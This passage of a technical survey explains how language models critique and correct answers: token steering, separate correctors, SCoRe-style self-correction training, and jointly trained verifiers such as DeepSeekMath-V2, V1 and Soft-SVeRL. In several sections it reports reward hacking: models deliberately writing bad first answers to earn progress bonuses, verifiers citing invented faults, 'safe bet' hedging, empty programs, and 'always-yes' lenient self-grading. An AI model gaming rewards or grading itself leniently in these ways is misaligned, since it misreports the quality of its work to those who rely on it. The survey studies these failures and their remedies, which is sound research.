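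Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. Their method resembles STV, except that the teacher's extra information is the weak model's critique and the student is the generator. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The method also relied on an answer key to filter out misleading critiques, keeping a critique only if the revised answer was correct. This filter would not be available for tasks too hard for anyone to grade, which are the main reason for wanting weak critics.

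The critic's job in these experiments was also easier than a verifier's job in a loop, because the strong model always revised and could disregard a poor critique. In a loop, any error the verifier cannot detect reaches the reader. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) defines a verifier's blind-spot rate as the share of wrong answers it accepts, and points out that a system without an answer key cannot distinguish these answers from correct ones. If the system also trains on the answers it accepts, it will learn those errors as if they were right. A weak critic may therefore be good enough to suggest improvements to a strong model's answer but poor at judging when that answer is finished.

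## How is the component that writes the correction designed?

Even an accurate discriminator helps only if its judgement changes the final text, which it can do in three ways. The generator could write several answers to the February 1900 question, and the discriminator could pick the one it scores highest. The discriminator could also act during the writing, making 28 more likely than 29 after "February 1900 had". Or it could write a critique, which a corrector reads before writing a new answer.

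Choosing among finished answers is the simplest of these approaches because it needs no change to the generator, but it cannot help when every answer is wrong. Researchers tried to overcome this limit by steering the generator word by word.

### Steering the next word

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, combined this probability with a classifier's estimate that the text would still be acceptable with that word added:

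$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{class}}(y_t = c)^{\gamma}$$

Here $x_t$ is a candidate for the next word, $y_t$ is the label the classifier gives the text, and $c$ is the label the designer wants, such as "not contradictory". $\gamma$ sets how much weight the classifier has, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In one example, the text so far is "I like sports, but dislike". The language model gives "sports" a probability of 0.25 and "the" 0.20. The classifier gives "sports" 0.05, because the sentence would contradict itself, and gives "the" 0.99. With $\gamma = 1$, the products of the two probabilities are 0.0125 for "sports" and 0.198 for "the", so "the" becomes about 16 times as likely as "sports".

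An earlier method, FUDGE, did something similar with a separate classifier, which had to examine each candidate word individually. DIRECTOR's classifier shares almost all its layers with the language model and scores the whole vocabulary at once. Arora and colleagues tested both by sending toxic comments to a chatbot with 400 million parameters, which tended to reply in the same tone:

| Method | Replies that a separate classifier judged safe | Seconds per reply |
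|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Choosing among finished replies | 74.6% | 0.25 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.32 |

Human judges considered 107 of DIRECTOR's 150 replies safe, compared with 54 of the original chatbot's 150.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-Aware and Hate-Mitigating Counterspeech Generation via Dual-Discriminator Guided LLMs*, applied the idea to a kind of rebuttal. Their system, DART, writes counterspeech, meaning replies to hate speech that aim to reduce hostility. One discriminator estimates whether the reply fits a requested style, such as informative or humorous, and another estimates whether it will calm the other speaker. At each position, DART samples a few candidate words $w$ from the language model and uses the one with the best combined score:

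$$s(w) = \gamma_{\text{LM}} \log p_{\text{LM}}(w) + \gamma_r D_r(w) + \gamma_c D_c(w)$$

$D_r$ is the score for reducing hostility, $D_c$ the score for style, and the three $\gamma$s are weights.

To train the hostility discriminator, Wang and colleagues needed to know how hateful speakers respond to different replies. They had an uncensored language model play the speaker, and measured the hostility of its messages with a classifier and a list of hateful words. A false claim about gay men, for example, scored 0.712. When the reply cited research, the simulated speaker apologised, and the hostility score fell to 0.116. When the reply condemned sweeping generalisations, the speaker repeated the claim, and the score was 0.570. The discriminator learned to distinguish replies that produced large drops in hostility from those that produced small ones.

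DART reduced hostility by 0.519 on average, compared with 0.449 without the hostility discriminator. But this test used the same simulated speaker that had supplied the training labels. When a larger model simulated the speaker, DART's reduction was 0.451, almost the same as the 0.449 of DialoGPT, a much older chatbot. The discriminator may therefore have learned mainly which replies reduce hostility in one particular model. The score also measures hostile wording, not belief. In one conversation, the speaker's hostility fell to 0.027 after another system's reply, although it still expressed its original view.

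DIRECTOR and DART are now mostly of historical interest. Their discriminators have to judge unfinished text, which is feasible when checking for rudeness but much harder when checking whether a long calculation is correct. Both methods also need the generator's word probabilities, and DIRECTOR has to be trained as part of the generator. Current models can take a critique as input instead, which requires no access to their internals. Some newer systems still steer a model before it finishes, but in larger units. For example, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* chooses among candidate actions.

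### Prompting the generator again

The cheapest corrector is the generator itself, prompted a second time. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They compared Self-Refine, which criticises and rewrites the answer, with their own method, Self-Thought. In Self-Thought, the model first restates the task as a template that lists the given values, the rules and the type of problem, and then writes a new answer with the template in view. They report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all problems, from which the recovery and harm rates follow:

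| Model | First answer | After Self-Refine | Recovery, harm | After Self-Thought | Recovery, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.8% | 25.5% | 18%, 63% | 87.8% | 83%, 5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 33.7% | 33%, 65% | 37.8% | 37%, 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 52.0% | 33%, 45% | 85.7% | 80%, 13% |

Self-Refine made about half or more of the correct answers incorrect in all three cases. GPT-4o still improved overall because so few of its initial answers were correct.

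Self-Thought raised the average over five tasks for all four models tested, by 24 points for GPT-4o-mini but only 3 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of this gain may not come from correction, since a clear statement of the rules would probably help on a first attempt too. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, went from sorting 55% of word lists correctly to sorting all of them. Templates written by a larger model also helped smaller models, which suggests that part of what the smaller models lacked was an understanding of the task.

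### Training a separate corrector

A designer can instead train a second model only to improve answers. *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) does this without human-written corrections. The generator first writes many answers to each training question, and a value function $v$ scores them. For example, a program written to solve an arithmetic problem gets a value of 1 if it outputs the right answer and 0 otherwise. The method then pairs an answer $y$ with a higher-value answer $y'$ to the same question $x$, and the corrector learns to turn $y$ into $y'$.

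An answer may have many better partners, so the method samples pairs with a probability that depends on two things:

$$\mathbb{P}(x, y, y') \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[v(y') - v(y)] + \beta\, s(y, y')\big)$$

The first term favours large improvements, and the second favours pairs with high similarity $s$, so the corrector learns to make small edits. For the February question, "1900 is divisible by 4, so 29 days" would tend to be paired with an answer that adds the exception for century years, and less often with one that reaches 28 by a completely different method. The corrector's own outputs then join the pool, so it also learns from new mistakes and corrections.

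Requiring the second answer in a pair to be better than the first matters much more than how the pairs are weighted. On a mixture of arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 62.4% without this requirement, but only to 77.3% when all valid pairs were equally likely. On GSM8K, leaving the corrector's own outputs out of the pool lowered accuracy from 24.0% to 17.6%.

Welleck and colleagues tested the corrector in two ways, by letting it revise every answer and by using the answer key to send it only the wrong ones. The difference between the two results is the share of problems on which it spoiled a right answer, so both rates can be worked out. The generator and corrector here each had 1.3 billion parameters:

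| Problems | First answer | All answers revised | Only wrong answers revised | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (easy) | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98% | 1% |
| Four arithmetic datasets | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 57% | 10% |
| GSM8K (harder) | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% | 17% | 35% |

On GSM8K, the corrector more than doubled the score, even though it was twice as likely to make a right answer wrong as to fix a wrong one. At these rates, it would lower the score of any generator that starts above 33%.

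This matters for the study's finding that the small corrector could improve GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. An instruction-trained version of GPT-3 rose from 36.8% to 45.0% on GSM8K, but in this experiment the corrector revised only wrong answers. If it had revised every answer and spoiled right ones at the rate in the table, accuracy would have fallen to about 32%. The result for toxic text is stronger because the corrector revised everything in that test. For GPT-3, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 18.2% to 2.5%.

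Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small model to rewrite the answers of larger chatbots. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised a collection of answers to be more helpful, harmless and honest, and left good answers as they were. The small model, called Aligner, first learned to copy answers unchanged and then learned to produce the revised versions. If $x$ is the question, $y_o$ the original answer, $y_c$ the corrected one and $\mu_\phi$ the small model, training minimises

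$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)$$

The copying stage gives Aligner a safe starting point, since most of a typical answer should be kept. Afterwards, Aligner edits poor answers more heavily than good ones, rather than simply choosing between copying and rewriting. Ji and colleagues found a pattern in its internal activations that controls how much it edits. Strengthening this pattern made Aligner rewrite more, and weakening it made Aligner copy the answer almost unchanged.

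Because Aligner needs only the text of an answer, it can correct commercial models whose weights are secret. An Aligner trained once was used with 11 different models. The version with 7 billion parameters improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on two sets of safety-related questions. The 68.9% helpfulness gain in the study's summary comes from two other datasets, which test empathy and reasoning about dialogues.

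The gains in truthfulness were much smaller, averaging 4.0% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The weak model Alpaca-7B improved by 11.8%, GPT-3.5 did not change, and GPT-4 became 1.2% worse. One would expect this if Aligner mostly learned how a good answer should sound. A small model can learn to soften an unsafe reply or expand an unhelpful one, but it can rarely supply a fact that a much larger model lacks. Aligner also did not always beat asking the large model to criticise itself. Self-criticism raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for Aligner, although Aligner did better on harmlessness.

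A separate corrector also has to run after the first model, which adds computation and delay. *Stream Aligner* (2025) reduces the delay by correcting one sentence at a time. The corrector copies each sentence if it is good and rewrites it otherwise. The larger model then continues from the corrected text, so an early mistake is less likely to affect later sentences.

### Teaching one model to answer and correct

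Training the generator to correct its own work avoids the need for a second model. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the obvious approach, which is to show the model examples of good corrections. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems and then try again, after a message that there might be an error in its solution. One method, STaR, trained the model on the cases where the second attempt had fixed the first. Another, Pair-SFT, simply joined a wrong solution to a right solution of the same problem. The table compares these with SCoRe, the reinforcement-learning method that Kumar and colleagues developed next. They too report shares of all problems, which the table converts to recovery and harm rates:

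| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with added examples of right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with added examples of right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

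Every STaR training example begins with a wrong answer, so none show the model leaving a correct answer unchanged. Adding examples with correct first answers stopped the model from making correct answers wrong, but it also fixed fewer wrong ones. With Pair-SFT, the same addition led the model to never change its answer.

Imitation also suffers from distribution shift, a mismatch between the errors in the training examples and the errors the model makes later. As training continued, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of old solutions but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, on programming tasks, Pair-SFT repaired another model's programs almost as well as SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%), but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points when it revised its own.

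Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. But ordinary reinforcement learning still failed, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by improving on its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Training favoured repetition, and the model soon rarely changed its answers, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

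SCoRe addresses the collapse in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(y_2) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r(y_2)$ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities for the first answer differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Since the model can't gain by improving its first answer, it has to learn to make useful changes in the second.

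In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus for progress, $\alpha\,[r(y_2) - r(y_1)]$. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of $\alpha$ above 1. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, used 10 when they repeated the method, which gives these rewards for the second attempt:

| First attempt → second attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
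|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 11 |
| Right → right | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 |
| Right → wrong | −10 |

A model could earn a large bonus for progress by writing a bad first answer and then fixing it. Abbasloo and Cheng saw this happen while developing a related reward. SCoRe's results show little sign of it. First-attempt accuracy rose on the mathematics problems and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on the programming test HumanEval, a difference of two problems.

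Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction in mathematics by 15.6 points. Revising lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4, so most of the improvement came from preventing that loss. A stricter comparison is with a model given ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, whose first attempts were 61.8% correct. SCoRe's final answers were 64.4% correct, 2.6 points better, but required a second attempt. On HumanEval the second attempt added 12.2 points, although that test has only 164 problems.

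Using half of a budget of 32 solutions per problem for second attempts also appears to be worthwhile. Majority voting over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, correcting each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Both the first stage and the progress bonus contributed to SCoRe's result. Final accuracy was 61.4% without the first stage and 62.6% without the bonus.

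### What later methods kept and changed

Later methods have kept the principle that a model should practise on its own current mistakes. Wu and Raghunathan apply it to a generator trained in the loop with a verifier, and Critique-RL applies it to the critic. The main change is in the feedback. SCoRe's model receives only a general warning that its answer might be wrong, whereas newer systems give the model a specific objection.

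Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, has a model answer a question, argue against its own answer in a separate context, decide whether the objection is right, and then give a final answer. The model writes the objection even when its first answer is correct, so it has to learn when to ignore the objection. Training rewards the model for a correct first answer, a correct final answer and a correct judgement of the objection, and equally penalizes abandoning a right answer and rejecting a valid objection.

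They compared this with SCoRe on Qwen3-8B. The first two columns of results average nine benchmarks, on which each model faced its own objections. The last two come from a set of 327 questions on which every model received the same first answers and the same objections:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | First answer right | Final answer right | Right answer kept against a wrong objection | Wrong answer fixed after a right objection |
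|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | 49.6% | 88.3% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | 89.4% | 58.3% |

SCoRe gave better answers than the untrained model but was no better at defending them against opposing arguments. The test is somewhat unfair because SCoRe's training included no such arguments. Still, a system that receives criticism from users or other models will face them, and a general tendency to revise does little to help it reject the bad ones.

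Self-Disagreement made the model much harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. The average of the last two columns rose by only 5 points, so most of the change is that the model revises its answers less readily. For Gemma-2 9B, the same average rose by 17 points, which is better evidence that the training taught the model to tell good objections from bad ones. After training, the Qwen model's objections to its own answers no longer did harm, but they hardly corrected anything, and its final answers on the nine benchmarks were just 0.3 points better than its first answers.

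### Do correctors use good feedback?

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use good feedback by giving the critic the right answer. Whenever a model got a question wrong, the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, compared the attempt with the right answer, and with a full solution where one existed, and explained what to fix. A filter hid the final answer if the feedback gave it away. The model then tried again with all its earlier attempts and feedback in view, for up to ten attempts in total.

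Good feedback helped considerably. With it, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But no model reached the accuracy it would have had by using all the feedback, and on AIME even the best models fell 15 to 25 percentage points short.

Jiang and colleagues then used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still had wrong at the end. Depending on the dataset and version, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model failed to apply clear and accurate feedback. Most of the others involved poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. The word "resistance" may be misleading, since a model can accept a correction and still be unable to carry it out. For example,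 no model scored above 20% on multiplication with an unfamiliar set of rules.

GPQA's multiple-choice questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected one would be right by its fourth attempt at the latest. But Llama-4-Maverick reached just about 86% accuracy after ten attempts when told only that each answer was wrong. The models often returned to the same one or two options even after being told those were wrong.

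Making the models' outputs more random helped very little. Having them write 25 answers at each attempt and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but they still fell short of the target. Jiang and colleagues also looked for a cause and found that models were not noticeably more resistant to correction when they were more confident, when the subject was more familiar or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

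The feedback in these experiments was good but not perfect. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a study by a different group, used tasks for which a simple program can give complete and correct feedback. A model might have to write a text with an exact number of words, put certain words in certain positions, or write a given number of sentences without using forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, such as how many words to add or delete. They tested 19 models on 480 cases of each of three types, with up to eight revisions per case:

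| Model | Exact length | Required words and positions | Combined sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

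These tasks concern length and wording, not factual errors, so a model's performance on them may not indicate how well it can correct a date or repair a proof. The results do show that correct feedback is not enough for many models, even when the task requires no knowledge, though the two best models almost always succeeded.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested whether some models succeed more often only because they start with better drafts. They gave different models the same drafts to revise in 240 of the exact-length cases. With Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama did even better with the other models' drafts. It succeeded in 85.4% of cases with GLM's drafts, compared with 8.3% for GLM itself. The differences therefore come mainly from how the models revise.

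A further test kept the draft fixed and varied the change in word count requested in the feedback. Each model had its own consistent pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words and add too few. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything between deleting 10 words and adding 20. Larger Qwen3 models did not consistently follow the requests more closely.

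When a model failed, it had usually repeated a draft that the program had already rejected. Exact copies of earlier drafts appeared in 84.8% of failed attempts at exact length, and in 78.7% and 90.2% of failures on the other two types. About half or more of the failures ended with the same draft three times in a row. Among exact-length cases still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the current draft was from the target.

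The old drafts in the conversation might make this repetition more likely. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting the earlier conversation once a model had started to repeat itself, leaving only the task, the current draft and its feedback. On exact-length tasks, the share of next drafts that were new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. The final success rate rose much less, by 11 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5 points to 8.3% for GLM. On the other tasks, deleting the conversation sometimes made repetition worse.

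A system can easily detect an exact repeat, and these results suggest that it should then try something other than another revision. Deleting the history still leaves the model with the failed draft, but restarting from the task alone would remove both. Aletheia can already choose between repairing a solution and restarting. Passing the draft to a different model may work better still, since Llama often fixed drafts that the models that wrote them could not.

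## What happens when the generator and the discriminator train each other?

Most of the training methods so far change one component and keep the other fixed. Critique-RL, for example, trains a critic to work with a fixed generator. A fixed discriminator has only learned to catch the kinds of error in its training examples. Suppose a discriminator has learned to reject answers which say that February 1900 had 29 days because 1900 is divisible by 4. A generator that trains against it will stop making this mistake, but it may start making a subtler one, such as "1900 is a century year, so it must also be divisible by 100, which it is". If the discriminator accepts this, the generator earns a reward for it, and further training makes the error more common.

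The discriminator, in turn, needs the new errors to improve. Once someone has labelled them, it can learn to catch them, and its verdicts become a better reward for the generator. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the examples have to be recent. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both to write programs and to judge them. One version judged programs it had just written, while another judged programs the original model had written before training began. The version with fresh examples did better on all three programming benchmarks.

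### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, repeats this cycle several times for mathematical proofs. To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these on three levels:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
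| 0.5 | Sound overall, but with minor errors or omitted details |
| 0 | Contains a fatal error or a critical gap |

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis that lists any faults, and ends with a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score is $s$, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided its response has the required format. Giving a fatally flawed proof 0.5 therefore earns half the reward, and giving it 1 earns nothing.

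This reward has a loophole, because it depends on the score and ignores the analysis. A verifier that gives a flawed proof 0 earns full marks even if the fault it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and its rating became a factor in the verifier's reward:

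$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis that gives the right score but cites an invented fault now earns nothing if the meta-verifier rates it 0. On validation proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The verifier had just been trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, which also measured this improvement, so some of the rise may come from analyses that the meta-verifier overrates. The verifier's scores were no more accurate than before, so meta-verification seems to have improved only the reasons it gives for them.

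### Rewarding the generator for admitting errors

The generator's basic reward is the verifier's score for its proof. To counter its tendency to declare its own proofs correct, Shao and colleagues had it follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

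$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high if the generator's score for itself agrees with the verifier's and its analysis is sound. If the format and the analysis are perfect, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

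A generator that cannot solve a problem scores 0.24 if it admits this and 0 if it claims to have solved it. Writing bad proofs and accurately identifying their faults is still a poor strategy, because a correct proof scores at least 0.76. The best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible while reasoning, before writing the final response.

However, the reward does not encourage the generator to express doubt. Suppose a proof is either perfect or fatally flawed, and the generator has a 60% chance of being right if it scores the proof 1. A score of 1 then earns the full $R_Z$ 60% of the time, a score of 0 earns it 40% of the time, and a score of 0.5 always earns half. The generator gets the highest expected reward by giving a 1, so a 1 from a single assessment may mean little more than "probably right", which is a good reason to require many separate checks before trusting a proof.

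The verifier's mistakes also affect the generator's training. If the verifier misses an error, the generator earns the full reward for writing a wrong proof and declaring it perfect.

### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and mathematicians need longer to label each proof. Shao and colleagues gradually automated this work. For each new proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses. Whenever one reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and the report counts as valid if most checks confirm it. The proof receives the lowest score from any analysis, as long as enough valid analyses support that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof receives a 1. Unclear cases go to a mathematician or are left out of the data.

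For example, suppose the procedure requires two valid analyses, and eight analyses of a proof give it scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the meta-verifier confirms the faults behind both zeros, the label is 0, even though most analyses found no faults. If it confirms only one of them, the case is unclear. If it confirms none of the three reported faults, the label is 1.

The procedure relies on two facts. Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and repeated attempts find faults that a single attempt misses. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a fault, eight independent analyses have a 17% chance of all missing it, and 64 have less than a one-in-a-million chance. But if the verifier can never detect the fault, more analyses don't help. The flawed proof then gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept others like it.

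In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure. Each round begins by training the verifier. The generator then starts as a copy of the verifier, and further training combines verifying and generating in one model, which is used to start the next round.

### Results in competitions

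For the hardest problems, the system keeps a pool of candidate proofs, starting with 64, and runs 64 analyses of each. In every round it takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revision for each pair. Over the maximum of 16 rounds, this can produce 8,192 revised proofs of one theorem. Mathematicians graded the proofs that the system scored highest:

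| Contest | Problems solved in full | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit for another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results reached the gold-medal standard. On the Putnam, the system scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. When the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof, which helps anyone deciding whether to rely on the proof.

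Another test used the 31 problems on the 2024 Olympiad's shortlist. The model wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it, making up to eight attempts in a row. Scores rose substantially with the number of attempts allowed. When the model ran this process 32 times per problem, the proofs it rated highest were much better than the average. DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs in this test, so the results are weaker evidence than the competition results.

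The competition results show that the whole system works, but not how much each part adds. Shao and colleagues do not report results for a generator trained without meta-verification, or for one trained without the reward for self-assessment.

### A replication that found little effect

Wu and Raghunathan came closer to testing meta-verification by itself when they trained a verifier with it in 2026 and found little effect. Their experiment differed from DeepSeek's in several ways:

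| | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model |
| Grader of the critiques | A model trained on mathematicians' ratings | GPT-5.2, as a substitute |
| Problems | Proofs, scored 0, 0.5 or 1 | Hard problems with a final answer, judged right or wrong |
| Generator | Trained in turn with the verifier | Fixed |
| Measure of success | Quality of the verifier's analyses | Share of problems solved after up to 20 rounds |

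The last difference matters most, because a critique can describe a real fault and still not help a corrector fix it. Better critiques on DeepSeek's measure therefore need not lead to more solved problems in the replication, so the two findings are compatible. DeepSeek has not shown that meta-verification improves the final proofs, and the replication differs too much from DeepSeek's setup to show that it doesn't. A more informative experiment would train DeepSeek's generator twice, once using a verifier with meta-verification and once using a verifier without it, and compare the final proofs.

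### Two ways to collapse in V1

A model that is both generator and discriminator can raise its total reward without improving at either task. Singh and colleagues found two such failures in V1.

V1's verifier compares two programs at a time and scores each from 1 to 10. When models score programs one at a time, they tend to give nearly everything top marks. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of its 16 programs a score of 10 out of 10, although only four of the 16 were correct. To choose among many programs, V1 runs a tournament that mostly pairs programs with similar records, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. With 64 model calls, Qwen3-4B solved about 45% of programming problems this way and about 33% when it scored each program alone.

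In training, tests show which programs are correct, so a program can compute the verifier's reward. Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a program, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $y$ be 1 if the program is correct and 0 if not. The obvious reward is $1 - |v - y|$, but with it the verifier learned to give every program a score near 0.5. Singh and colleagues call this the "safe bet" collapse. A verifier that can't tell whether a program is correct expects a reward of 0.5 whatever score it gives, so nothing pushes it away from the middle. Their remedy is to pay the reward only if the score is within 0.2 of the truth:

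$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - |v - y| & \text{if } |v - y| \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of 0.5 now earns nothing, while a guess of 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average. This stops the verifier from hedging, but also from using the middle of the scale to express real uncertainty.

DeepSeek's verifier has the same kind of reward but without the threshold, and Shao and colleagues do not report a collapse. One possible reason is that a score of 0.5 has a definite meaning on their scale, and the verifier has to justify it by naming minor faults that the meta-verifier can check.

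The second failure is the "empty solution loop". If the verifier trains on pairs of wrong programs, the generator may start to write empty programs. These are easy to identify as wrong, so the verifier gets a high reward, which outweighs the reward the shared model loses by solving nothing. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

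With both safeguards, joint training also improved the generator. Without checking at test time, the jointly trained model solved 8.7 percentage points more problems on the CodeContests benchmark than a model trained only to write programs, and nearly 3 points more on two other benchmarks. Both models trained on eight responses per problem, but the joint model used half of them for judging. Singh and colleagues tested this with one small model, on a task where running the tests gives reliable labels.

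### Inflated approvals in Soft-SVeRL

Without tests or an answer key, a model that grades itself can simply become more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using instructions that contain several requirements. For each instruction, a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a verifier answers them for each response. The reward is the share of questions answered Yes. If the instruction asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

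The checklist makes judging easier. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged whole responses, it accepted only 48% of those that met every requirement. When it judged one requirement at a time, it recognised 87% of the requirements that were met. Dash and colleagues used this model and a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, as separate, fixed verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model's score on IFEval, the test of precise instructions, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with the smaller verifier and to 85.0% with the larger.

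Dash and colleagues then had the model verify its own responses while it trained, with no safeguards. After 400 steps, its IFEval score had fallen to 55.1%. The verifier had drifted towards answering Yes to almost everything, which they call "always-yes collapse".

They give two reasons for it. First, the model's errors as a generator and as a verifier have a common source, so it tends to approve the mistakes it is most likely to make. Second, because both roles use the same weights, a training update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the verifier more lenient, and nothing in the training favors the first. Another result suggests that the second problem caused most of the damage. When a fixed copy of the original model served as the verifier, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it had started.

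Soft-SVeRL adds several safeguards. The verifier votes more than once on each checklist question, which reduces random error. It also trains on "gold" examples with known labels, and on "replayed" examples from the current generator. A replayed example counts as a Yes if at least 75% of the votes were Yes and as a No if at most 37.5% were, and training ignores the cases in between. Finally, a penalty applies when the verifier votes Yes on a question about a response that fails the checklist as a whole. These are the results after 100 training steps:

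| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Gold examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
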